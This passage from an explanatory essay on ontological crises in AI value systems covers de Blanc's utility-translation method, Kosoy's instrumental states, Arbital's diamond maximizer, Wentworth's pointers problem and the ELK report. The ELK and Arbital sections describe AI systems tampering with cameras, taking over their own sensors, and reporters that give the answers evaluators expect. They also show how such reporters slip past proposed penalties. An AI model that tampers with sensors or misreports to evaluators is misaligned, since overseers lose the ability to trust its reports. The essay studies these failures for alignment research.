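where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the two sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes disagree. The version here follows his explanation in words.) For two distributions p and q,

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

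This is zero when q equals p. It grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under p, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under p. De Blanc always used the model's own matrix as p and the simulation as q.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a discussion of the paper on the web forum LessWrong, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, which is not symmetric. Another thought that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said he hoped to open the subject rather than close it. A case small enough to check by hand partly answers the question about the choice of measure.

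### From four squares to five

An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays in place if it walks into the wall at either end. Its sensor detects whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for that square and 0 for the other three. Squares 2 and 3 produce the same reading and differ only in their transitions, since one step left reaches the left end from square 2 but not from square 3.

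The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thought it should still go to the right end or, less plausibly, stop one step short of it because the corridor is longer than expected. He searched for φ and φ⁻¹ by hill-climbing, which starts from random matrices and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The best of ten runs gave this φ.

| Old square | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
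|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Since U is 1 only for old square 4, the bottom row gives the translated utilities. The new right end has utility 1 and every other new square has utility 0, as de Blanc had hoped. The new middle square has no single counterpart, and φ splits it almost evenly between old squares 2 and 3. If the goal had been to stand on old square 2, the new middle square would have about half the utility of new square 2.

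The fit is much worse in the middle of the corridor than at the ends. Suppose the agent steps right from new square 3. About half the time, φ places it on old square 2, and it moves to old square 3. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ then sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 and back to new square 3 with probability 0.283. The other half of the time, the agent starts on old square 3 and moves to the old right end, which φ⁻¹ maps to new square 5. The simulation therefore gives a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 ≈ 0.36 to new square 4, where the agent actually goes, and about 0.50 to new square 5. The goal still carries over despite this error because the right end has its own sensor reading.

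The divergence measure accounts for some of the blurring. If φ⁻¹ sent each old square to exactly one new square, at least one of the five new squares would have no old square mapped to it. The simulation would then never predict that the agent steps onto that square, although some step leads there, and the divergence would be infinite. It can be finite only if φ⁻¹ spreads the probability of at least one old square over several new ones. A measure that stays finite when the simulation misses a possible step might have allowed a map that ignores one of the squares.

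The same property rules out a mirror-image match, in which the new right end corresponds to the old left end. That map would predict "left end" where the agent reads "right end", so its score would also be infinite. The corridor is symmetrical, and only the anchors distinguish its ends. The mirror image would fit as well as the correct match only if we removed the labels from both the actions and the readings, because either set is enough to exclude it.

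The program's ten runs found several local optima of differing quality. A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves but that may be far from the best. De Blanc printed only the best solution he found, so his paper does not show what goals the agent would have had under the others. An agent that ran the search once might stop at a poor match and pursue whatever goal resulted. De Blanc also warned that the method is intractable for large ontologies.

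### A hidden lamp

More computing power would help with local optima, but not with choosing between two equally good matches. In an example invented for this report to test de Blanc's first requirement, the corridor also contains a lamp that is either always red or always green. The agent can neither sense nor affect the lamp, but programmers standing in the corridor can see it. Each of the four squares now has two versions, one for each lamp colour, which makes eight states.

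Let P be the matrix that exchanges red and green in every square. This exchange leaves the model exactly as it was:

PTˣP = Tˣ for both actions, and AP = A

Suppose the agent moves to a new model that is identical to the old one except that its states are unlabeled. One map sends red to red, and another swaps red and green throughout the corridor. Both are isomorphisms with a score of zero, the lowest possible. If the programmers wanted the lamp to be red, the first map keeps their goal and the second reverses it. Hill-climbing from a random start favours neither. The same ambiguity arises if the new corridor has five squares, because swapping the colours in the new model changes no term in the objective.

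No other formula that meets the same requirements could do better. Exchanging the colours in the new model gives back the same matrices, so a rule that depends only on structure must give the same φ before and after, which means φ = φP. Each new state must then have the same image as its twin of the other colour. But an isomorphism sends different states to different images, so De Blanc's first two requirements contradict each other in this case. A rule that satisfies the first must assign red and green the same utility, which leaves the agent with no preference about the lamp.

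Red and green fit the same role equally well here, as in Smith's permutation problem for colour words. Lewis requires that no other candidate comes equally close to fitting the role. De Blanc's objective lacks this condition, so it returns one of the two maps without indicating that the other was equally good.

The wrong choice can affect what the agent does even though the agent can neither see nor change the lamp. Suppose its goal is to stand at the right end if the lamp is red and at the left end if it is green, and that both models put the probability of red at 90 percent. Before the change, the agent walks right. If the search matches new red with old green, the agent then walks left. Including the probabilities in the objective could prevent this, because new red has a probability of 90 percent and old green only 10 percent. It would not help if both models gave the two colours even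 odds.

Other additions also break the symmetry, such as a sensor reading that depends on the colour or an action that turns the lamp red whatever colour it was. A button that changes either colour to the other would not break it, because the button's effect is the same after the colours are exchanged. If the lamp could fade from red to green but never back, the structure alone would be enough to tell the colours apart.

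Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, instead rules out goals of this kind. She gives a similar example, in which two hypotheses disagree about which action the agent should take and no experiment can produce evidence about which is correct. The states that differ in value have no observable difference. She compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same regardless of the monster's condition.

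Kosoy's fix is to assign value only to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies the probability of every future observation under every course of action the agent might take. Two states that no experiment could distinguish count as one, so red and green become the same state and the agent can no longer have the goal about red. But every remaining goal applies automatically to any model the agent might adopt, since every such model predicts observations. Kosoy writes that this avoids de Blanc's translation problem, and that she does not know whether his method would produce a goal of the kind she allows.

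Instrumental states let the agent care about more than its current inputs. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent that wants paperclips uses levers on a closed box to work machinery that shapes scrap metal inside. Opening the box's shutter lets the agent see the metal but also makes the machinery ruin it. The agent should therefore keep the shutter closed most of the time, and it can still value the paperclips it isn't looking at. Kosoy proves that for every goal she allows, some experiment gives the right value on average.

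The restriction also excludes some goals that people might reasonably want an agent to have. A robot bodyguard may need to block a bullet with its own body. If every state after the robot's destruction gives it the same empty observation, these states all count as one, and the robot cannot prefer the outcome in which its client lives. Kosoy discusses several ways around this, including one that gives up on proving that the agent will learn to do well. The hidden lamp raises a related difficulty. The agent cannot distinguish red from green, but the programmers can, and they might have good reasons to care which color the lamp is. In that case they need a further anchor, such as a camera.

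### The diamond maximizer

De Blanc's crisis starts when an agent replaces one ontology with another. But if the designers write the agent's prior (the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence) in the same ontology as its utility function, the agent never makes that switch. Evidence that fits the ontology badly will either confuse the agent more and more or lead it to explain its observations in the original terms, if those terms are flexible enough. The utility function still applies, but it may no longer have anything to do with what the designers meant.

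Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through an example of such an agent. Arbital was an online reference project started by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk. The example is a program that, given unlimited computing power, should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and the problem is how to write it. Diamond was meant to be an easy goal because it seems to have a crisp definition: carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The page describes two separate obstacles.

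- **Unknown substrate.** We may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but there may be something beneath the quarks.
- **Unknown representation.** We may know exactly what diamonds are and still not know how to find them in the agent's model.

De Blanc's agent with the quantum model faces the first obstacle. The engineer at the vault, with her four unlabeled variables, faces the second. De Blanc's formal method avoids the second obstacle because it starts from a complete table of the new model's states and transitions.

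Arbital shows how hard the second obstacle can be with AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that considers every program up to a certain length and running time that predicts its sensor inputs. We know what such a program's outputs mean, because they have to match the feed from the agent's webcam, but we don't know what happens inside the program. One successful program might simulate a huge universe in which a civilization evolves and is motivated to predict the webcam feed. To count diamonds, we would have to find the civilization, decode its thoughts, and hope that it had worked out how many diamonds there are in our world. If we rewarded pictures of diamonds instead, the agent could take control of the webcam and show itself those pictures.

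Suppose programmers who know only the physics of 1900 fix the representation in advance. Their agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms, each with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts type 6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type 6 atoms. This removes the problem of unknown representation. But our universe is not made of classical atoms, and the agent will eventually see the results of quantum experiments.

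AIXI-atomic has no hypothesis that describes these results directly. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. Arbital does not predict what it would do. The agent has kept its ontology and its goal, as it should according to the argument about a shared prior, but it no longer values any diamond we could point to. So keeping one ontology only moves the problem to an earlier stage, when the designers have to connect that ontology to the world.

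A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls the task of producing this behaviour "utility rebinding" and states that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's objective is arguably such a formula, but only for models small enough to write out in full.

Trouble may arise before the agent discovers any new physics. A realistic agent would use several levels of description at once, such as wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what lies beneath quarks. The page adds that no one had a formal theory of how to reason with probabilities across several levels.

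### Finding carbon by description or by cause

Arbital suggests two ways to find diamonds in a model whose representation changes. Both need a hypothesis space more transparent than the set of all programs, such as one that contains only causal models. This restriction helps identify diamonds because "the cause of this picture" has a definite meaning in a causal model but not in an arbitrary program. It might still fail if the simplest causal model simulates some other program.

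The first way is to describe the structure of diamond and search for whatever fits. In Arbital's sketch, a program searches for things W made of six smaller things X near six Y and six Z, where shared Xs bind each W to four similar ones in a tetrahedral arrangement. X, Y and Z correspond to electrons, protons and neutrons. The program could repeat the search each time the model changes, even if no one knows in advance what the model's diamond category will look like. The description is very close to a Ramsey sentence, although Arbital does not mention Ramsey.

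Taken literally, the description is both too narrow and too broad. It excludes carbon-13, which has seven neutrons, and carbon-14, which has eight, even though they form the same bonds. Arbital discusses carbon-14 as an open question about what the agent should value, and compares it to the question of whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. The description also fits a diamond made of antimatter, with positrons for X, antiprotons for Y and antineutrons for Z. (That example is not Arbital's.) We would need an anchored example, such as the carbon in the agent's own casing, to exclude it.

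The second way is to show the agent labeled pictures and define diamonds as what causes them. As in Lewis's causal descriptivism, the role then includes the history of our samples. But a picture also has other causes, such as the photographer and the light that reached the lens. If one of the pictures shows a glass copy, either the definition includes glass or something has to mark that picture as a mistake. Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers when several candidates match, rather than spread its efforts over all of them. But to ask, the agent has to find its programmers in its model, which is the same kind of problem as finding diamonds there.

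Arbital also describes a stranger problem, which it credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A distant superintelligence could run many simulations of the agent, giving them the same inputs the agent receives on Earth. If the agent can predict this and can't tell whether it is in a simulation, the most probable cause of its diamond pictures may be whatever the superintelligence chooses. The definition would then fit the pictures exactly but pick out something unrelated to diamonds.

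A commenter on the page doubted that the problem deserved this treatment, seeing it as an artifact of the toy example. Diamonds are simple enough to tempt people into specifying a world model by hand, the commenter argued, but nobody would consider doing that for real human values. In the commenter's view, an agent that learned from its perceptions what "programmer" means could use the same method to learn what the word means under a new theory of physics. Months later the commenter still considered this a serious objection and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached it independently.

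The objection is valid against designs like AIXI-atomic, where someone hard-codes the goal. It is a less convincing reason to set the problem aside, since a method that learns from perceptions has to learn about diamonds rather than things that look like diamonds to the people who label the pictures. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but found this a strange way to attack it.

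### The pointers problem

In de Blanc's method, the programmers write the old ontology themselves. If the goal is to serve human values in general, the old ontology is the one in people's heads, and nobody can write down its transition matrices. Wentworth (2020) restated the difficulty for this case in *The Pointers Problem*. He modelled a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world and a utility function, and observed that the function's inputs are mostly latent variables. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from what they see and hear.

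People also care about the actual values of these variables rather than their own estimates. Wentworth gives the example of an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as highly as one without a genocide. When a picture of a news broadcast shows mass graves, the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

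Wentworth defines the pointers problem as two questions. The first is which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do. The second is what "correspond" means here. De Blanc had answered the second question with a formula for his finite models, but Wentworth left it open and considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time.

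The words "if any" are the largest addition to de Blanc. Wentworth thought that a solution should establish when a latent variable corresponds to anything at all, as well as what it corresponds to. For example, a person might want ghosts to be actually happy, not just happy as far as anyone can tell, but there are no ghosts. Philosophers would call this a case of no realizer. Pärnpuu had discussed similar cases as "warrantless goals", such as finding one's sister when one has no sister.

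De Blanc's method does not do the first of these, as another invented case shows. Suppose the agent in the four-square corridor discovers that there is no corridor. Its new model has a single state, in which the sensor shows "left end" a quarter of the time, "right end" a quarter of the time and "neither" half the time, whatever the agent does. The map φ is now one column of four probabilities, and the objective is lowest when each is ¼, so the model's only state is worth ¼. A person would say that the goal of standing at the right end no longer makes sense, but the method still returns a number, just as it did when the goal carried over perfectly.

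Trees are a more hopeful example. Wentworth argued that "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs in many places, so an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. An alien or an AI with a very different model could recognise the pattern too, because the pattern is useful for prediction. Later work on natural latents turned this idea into conditions that a variable must meet.

Even where a match exists, a person's behaviour may not be enough to identify it. Many people care about the happiness of strangers whose lives they will never affect, so their choices can't reveal this concern. People may also care about things they have never thought about, so there may be no estimate in their heads for an AI to find. The evidence available to a person may not determine the value of a latent variable even in principle, as with the hidden lamp.

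Wentworth described a dilemma for the AI. If it uses the human's model, its predictions will be wrong wherever that model is wrong. Someone from a premodern society could not judge a plan involving genetic engineering, because their model contains nothing that corresponds to it. If the AI uses its own better model, the inputs to the person's utility function may not exist in that model.

A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), separates this mismatch from neighbouring problems, such as people's limited ability to evaluate options. Its main example is depression. We usually talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes a person's symptoms, but many psychologists believe it is really a group of problems that reinforce one another. In the example, people cannot grasp the second picture but still want to get rid of depression, while an AI's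 model contains only the separate problems and the links between them.

If depression is a common cause of its symptoms, a pill that cures only a patient's insomnia leaves the other symptoms unchanged. If the symptoms sustain one another, better sleep also improves the patient's mood. No variable in the AI's model has the effects that people attribute to depression. The total severity of the symptoms might be a near-realization, since it rises and falls roughly when people say depression does, but it does not cause the symptoms. Whether it is close enough depends on which platitudes people would give up, and the AI's model does not contain that information.

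*Clarifications/Variations* warns against two easy solutions. The AI could aim to convince people that depression is gone, which is not what they wanted, or it could fall back on the human model and give patients poor treatment. The post also questions Wentworth's suggestion that the AI should look for the most faithful translation between the two models, because there may be no good translation. In that case, the AI should recognise the failure rather than use the best one available.

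The post proposes a different standard, which depends on the beliefs of the person who wants help. According to that person's own model, the AI's estimate of depression should track the true value. Agreeing with the person's estimate is not enough, because the AI could achieve that by deceiving them. A patient can come to believe that an eminent psychiatrist understands depression better than they do, and might in the same way come to trust an AI that has no single variable for depression.

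This makes people's judgment part of the definition, much as Chalmers and Jackson did. People may not trust that judgment either. The post gives the example of someone whose reasons for honesty and hard work all depend on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. If this person learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep their values without the old reasons, drop every value that depended on ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway. They may not know which response is right, and would want to think carefully before an AI acted on their first reaction.

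## 2021: the direct translator in Eliciting Latent Knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers questions with clear answers, such as whether a diamond is still in a room. It sets aside harder cases, such as someone whose values depend on ancestral ghosts and who may not know what to ask of an AI after learning that the ghosts don't exist. The problem it poses, usually shortened to ELK, is how to train a model to answer truthfully when it has worked out the answer but the people asking cannot check it.

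*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes its core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues consider this essentially the same as Wentworth's pointers problem. They do not mention Ramsey or Lewis, so the comparisons with role definitions below are not theirs.

### Asking the SmartVault

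The SmartVault is a building that uses many sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. An AI operates the actuators because the best sequences of actions are too complicated for a person to follow. The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted videos by how good the outcome looks, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

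This search does not distinguish a diamond that is safe from one that looks safe. It may find actions that stop a thief, or actions that swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The owner could install more cameras to watch the first one, but Christiano and colleagues would rather not rely on this, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to guard against the security system itself. They want to use information already in the predictor. If the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will put a picture in front of the lens, its computation must somehow reflect the picture.

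To get at this information, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes adding a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Evaluators train the reporter on easy cases. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault, since its attempts at tampering would be obvious. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these cases will also do so when nobody can tell from the video what happened.

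The ELK report tests such hopes with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible predictor for which the strategy could produce a bad reporter. A single plausible counterexample defeats the strategy. A defeat therefore shows that the strategy is not guaranteed to work, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail in practice.

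### Two reporters with the same answers

In the main test case, the predictor does inference in a Bayes net, a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows from each node to the nodes that depend directly on it. The net specifies how probable each value of a node is, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Once we fix the values of some nodes, the net determines probabilities for the rest. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video, infers everything else, and outputs probabilities for the second part. The evaluators use a different Bayes net. They infer the values of its nodes from the actions and both parts of the video, then answer each question from the relevant nodes.

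Suppose the evaluators have a node for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for each position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. The translation is easy to describe. It searches the positions until it finds the diamond, checks which of the three human values covers that position, and sets the human node to that value.

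A reporter that does this for every human concept is a direct translator. Write s for everything the predictor has inferred about a case, T for the translation into human nodes, and Ans(q, …) for the way a person reads the answer to question q off those nodes. (The ELK report uses diagrams instead of these symbols.) The direct translator outputs

Ans(q, T(s))

There is another way to fill in the human nodes. Let V(s) be only the actions and the video, including its predicted second part, and let H be the inference a person would make on seeing them. The human simulator outputs

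Ans(q, H(V(s)))

Suppose a thief puts a perfect picture of the diamond on its pedestal in front of the camera and leaves with the real diamond. In s, the diamond is in the thief's pack, so T sets the location node to "inside a robber's pack" and the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone. But V(s) is a video of a diamond on a pedestal. A person watching it would conclude that the diamond was inside the SmartVault, so the human simulator gives that answer.

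In the training cases, the evaluators can tell what happened, so their beliefs are correct. Both reporters then give the same answers and have the same loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The labels therefore don't determine which reporter training will produce.

Any mistake by the evaluators favours the simulator. Suppose they label 10,000 cases and a thief fools them in three. The direct translator's answers differ from those three labels, while the simulator's match all 10,000, including the mistakes. Collecting more labels in the same way would add to the simulator's advantage. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage, such as penalising only answers that an evaluator is confident are wrong, or having an AI critic point out how an evaluator might be mistaken. They also argue that if training had an independent tendency to find the direct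 translator, a small enough number of errors would not overcome it. They therefore assume perfect labels for the rest of the analysis and look for such a tendency.

### The simulator as a mimic

The labeled cases give "the diamond is in the vault" a role, because whatever corresponds to it in the predictor should hold in the cases marked "yes" and fail in those marked "no". Two candidates meet this condition: the diamond's actual position as the predictor infers it, and what a viewer would conclude from the video.

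| Case | Diamond in the vault | Viewer concludes that it is |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | yes | yes |
| Thief carries it off in view of the camera | no | no |
| Thief tapes up a crooked photograph | no | no |
| Thief installs a perfect picture | no | yes |

The first three cases can appear in the training data with correct labels, but the fourth cannot, because the evaluators would wrongly label it "yes". The concept "what a viewer would conclude" is therefore a mimic. It fits the role in every case anyone can check, but it is not what the question is about. This mimic is harder to expose than Putnam's XYZ, which a chemist could tell from water, because the only test of the candidates is the evaluators' judgment, which the mimic copies.

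Philosophers dealt with mimics by adding causal history to the role. An evaluator could similarly train the reporter on another question, for example whether this is the same stone the owner put there yesterday. But the simulator answers as a viewer of the video would, and a viewer who sees an undisturbed diamond says yes. Adding platitudes can't distinguish the direct translator from the simulator if evaluators check them against the same video.

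Christiano and colleagues say that de Blanc's method has the same weakness. Suppose someone has tampered with the sensors in one state of the new model so that the readings match those in an innocent state. De Blanc's score is best when the map sends the tampered state to the innocent one, because the old model then predicts exactly the right readings. His method matches the two models using only actions and sensor readings, and successful tampering makes the readings look normal.

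### Better labels and the missing diamond node

One response is to find labels that a viewer could not have supplied. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the evaluators, and then label the results. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers three and exploits one of them, while a viewer considers three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the viewer gets this case wrong.

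The breaker answers with a reporter that reasons with the human Bayes net better than any one person does. It finds weakness number 9 because it checks for all hundred. It still fails when the SmartVault exploits a fact about transistors that is missing from the human net. The builder can respond by giving people AI assistants that help them do more science and extend the net. But gradient descent, which trains the predictor through many small adjustments, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process people can follow. A solution that needed vastly more computing power than the original system would not be competitive.

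The most ambitious version lets people adopt whatever Bayes net predicts best, using a speculative technique called imitative generalization. It searches for the changes to the human net that would most improve people's predictions. The builder hopes that the search adds nodes for transistors and leaves "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the ontology mismatch counterexample, the best net contains none of the familiar nodes, or keeps their names but changes what they stand for. People who adopted it could predict the video very well but could not label anything except the video.

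Christiano and colleagues think people could still make progress. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe hand us the code, along with the program that renders the simulation as video. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might need only a few years to understand them. We could watch the code run and try to match its parts to familiar things, and our understanding might "click into place" once we found the true match.

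Under Lewis's uniqueness condition, such a click would require that one correspondence fits well and no other comes equally close. Plausible answers can't establish this, because the human simulator gives exactly the answers that a viewer finds most plausible. People would also have to inspect how the answers depend on the code. Christiano and colleagues want an account of how people would do this for any Bayes net, but they don't have one. They think interpretability researchers, who try to read a network's knowledge directly from its internals, have to answer the same question. If the correct interpretation is more complex than the network itself, a flexible enough reporter can create the structure that researchers are looking for instead of finding it in the network. Later critics developed this worry by constructing scrambled interpretations.

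*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) returns to the problem of training on human feedback. It models the training environment as a causal diagram with nodes for the agent's decisions and rewards. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports do not include whether the sun was shining, so developers cannot directly reward the AI for getting that right. The paper's theorem is that no strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The strategy may instead produce an agent that simulates the evaluation. The theorem does not establish how likely this is, and it does not rule out strategies that also examine the computation inside the agent.

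In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to make better use of imperfect feedback by labeling each training example with a description of its evaluator. They then ask the model for answers suited to a stricter evaluator than any in training. In one test, a language model trained with rewards that favoured agreeing with the user judged whether the user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It wrongly agreed 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without labels, although three of the nine runs did not improve. People and language models already share the concept of a correct sum, so the test does not cover an ontology mismatch.

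### Five penalties for the human simulator

Since both reporters can match every label, the ELK report turns to regularizers. A regularizer adds a penalty for some feature of the reporter's computation, so that training minimises

loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With perfect labels, the two reporters have equal loss, and training should prefer whichever has the smaller penalty. The builder needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

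**Complexity.** The simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, including how every concept relates to the others. The direct translator needs only a description of each concept in the predictor's terms. These descriptions may be shorter than the human model, but their length depends on the predictor, while the size of the human model does not. The numbers in this table are invented and assume a human model of 1,000 concepts that takes 50,000 units to write down.

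| Predictor's terms | Translator, one concept | Translator, all 1,000 concepts | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | 5 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Molecules | 40 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Atoms | 300 | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Fields | 60,000 | 60,000,000 | 50,000 |

A penalty on length selects the direct translator in the first two rows and the simulator in the last two. The builder can instead train a separate reporter for a single question. The translator then needs just one concept, but the simulator still needs most of the human model to work out what a person would think. With this change, the penalty also selects the translator in the third row, but not in the fourth. Christiano and colleagues admit that a tower of physical theories is unrealistic and could not grow forever. They think that other mismatches could have the same effect and that translation may already be complex for existing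 networks.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a more precise version using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects such as "a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally". The direct translator needs the exact cell pattern of each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs the rules people use for how objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is shorter when the objects are large enough.

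The direct translator can save computation time by looking up results that the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator has to run human inference on a whole video to answer even one question. This advantage might grow as the predictor gets larger. But if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, even a brief look at each relevant node could take longer than human inference does.

The outcome depends on how hard the human inference is. Some inferences are practically impossible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but the direct translator may be unable to make them either, so they would give it no advantage. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as less damaging than the previous one. They leave open whether someone could design training questions that are slow to answer by simulation but quick by translation.

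**Downstream variables.** The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter for the total computation needed to produce the values it reads, as well as for its own computation. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and the screen rips an hour later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator also needs the predictor to compute the rip, because the rip affects what a viewer will believe.

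The counterexample reverses the order of events. A careful thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and later decides whether to steal the diamond. The viewer's belief is therefore settled before the diamond's fate. The bad reporter stops once it finds a good argument either that the diamond will be in the room or that a viewer will think it is. On average, it finishes sooner than a reporter that waits to establish whether the diamond will be in the room, and it reports that the diamond is safe.

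A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check, for example, whether nodes 38 and 187 have the same value, a test that would give nonsense for a predictor with different nodes. The simulator reads only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. The builder can therefore penalise reporters according to how many predictors they work with.

A simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor, comparing it with the predictor it is attached to, and giving nonsense answers if they differ. It then works with only one predictor. The description is short if the predictor is simple to state, which is possible even if the predictor has an enormous number of nodes, as when the same physical laws apply to every atom. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers a variant that also penalises reporters for coming close to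 working with many predictors.

The simulator's answers may look fine individually but form a strange pattern across many inputs. Suppose that in a typical case the SmartVault has a 1 percent chance of stopping the thief and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans also have a feature X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor has learned that X leads to tampering 49 percent of the time. People can see X but think it is irrelevant, so they still estimate a 1 percent chance of tampering.

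When X is present, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50 percent chance of looking safe. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 percent of cases, a real rescue in 1 percent and both in about 0.5 percent, as expected if the two were independent. The simulator answers as a person watching the same videos would. When the diamond looks safe, a person thinks tampering and rescue are equally likely explanations, so the simulator gives each a probability of about 25 percent. If the two were independent, both would occur together about 6 percent of the time. The simulator gives only about 0.25 percent, because either explanation makes the other unnecessary. The ELK report gives 0.5 percent, which is the share among videos that look safe. Evaluators could penalise this unexplained negative correlation.

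A reporter could pass the test by starting with the simulator's answers, searching for correlations of this kind, and adjusting the answers to cancel them. It would need to know where people's predictions are wrong. It could find out by running the huge predictor many times, but a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal most of the same errors. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human model, running this smaller model repeatedly would still take much less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight, and think some consistency check might still give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

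"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" described its overall results as encouraging, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. One of the ideas it considered most promising was to look at why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers fit together because the predictor's own variables do, whereas a simulator's fit together because it searches for a coherent story about each video. The paper had no definition of a "reason" that would turn this idea into an algorithm. If a powerful AI were available tomorrow, the paper's approach would be to train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject any plan if even one of them reported tampering.

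### What it takes for a model to know

Every counterexample depends on the claim that the predictor knows the diamond is gone, because otherwise the wrong answer would be an ordinary mistake. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge and do not expect one until someone solves the problem. They list informal signs that, taken together, make it hard to deny that a model knew the right answer, but they do not claim that any of the signs is necessary.

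Some of the signs concern the question. It should be about a definite thing in the world, called Z, and the right and wrong answers should be very different. The model should also understand how people use the words in the question and answer correctly when people can judge the truth. The other signs concern how Z and the model are connected.

- Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
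- Some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with Z, and the model has a lower loss because of this correlation.
- In the particular case, the same feature explains why the model's output has a lower loss than it would have had if the wrong answer had been right.

The first of these gives part of Z's world role. The other two give a computational role to a feature f inside the model. In Lewis's form, the central claim is

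∃f (f correlates with Z, and the model's loss is lower because it does)

The anchor terms include "correlates", "loss" and "because". So Christiano and colleagues test for knowledge by checking whether anything in the model plays a certain role, although they deny that they are defining knowledge.

In the toy vault from the opening section, if we fixed h₃, the model's variable for the diamond, at 0, the model would predict an empty scale when the scale reads ten grams, and its loss would rise. The glint variable h₂ passes almost as well if the lamp was on in nearly all the footage, because h₂ then also correlated strongly with the diamond and helped the model predict the glint correctly. The formula is satisfied if at least one such feature exists. That is enough to accuse a reporter of hiding something, but a researcher who wants to read the answer from the model needs to know which feature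 to look at.

The last sign also works better for some questions than for others. Suppose that, in the perfect picture example, the theft leaves no later trace. A working camera would have shown the thief at the pedestal, and the prediction of an undisturbed diamond would have been wrong. The predictor's low loss therefore depends on the tampering. It does not depend in the same way on whether the diamond is gone, because the picture would look identical if the thief had left the diamond in place. To apply the sign to the diamond, someone has to choose a counterfactual in which the diamond's presence would have made a visible difference. The ELK report requires only "some kind of counterfactual", and human judgment is the final authority under the report on what the model knew.

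### Only plain questions

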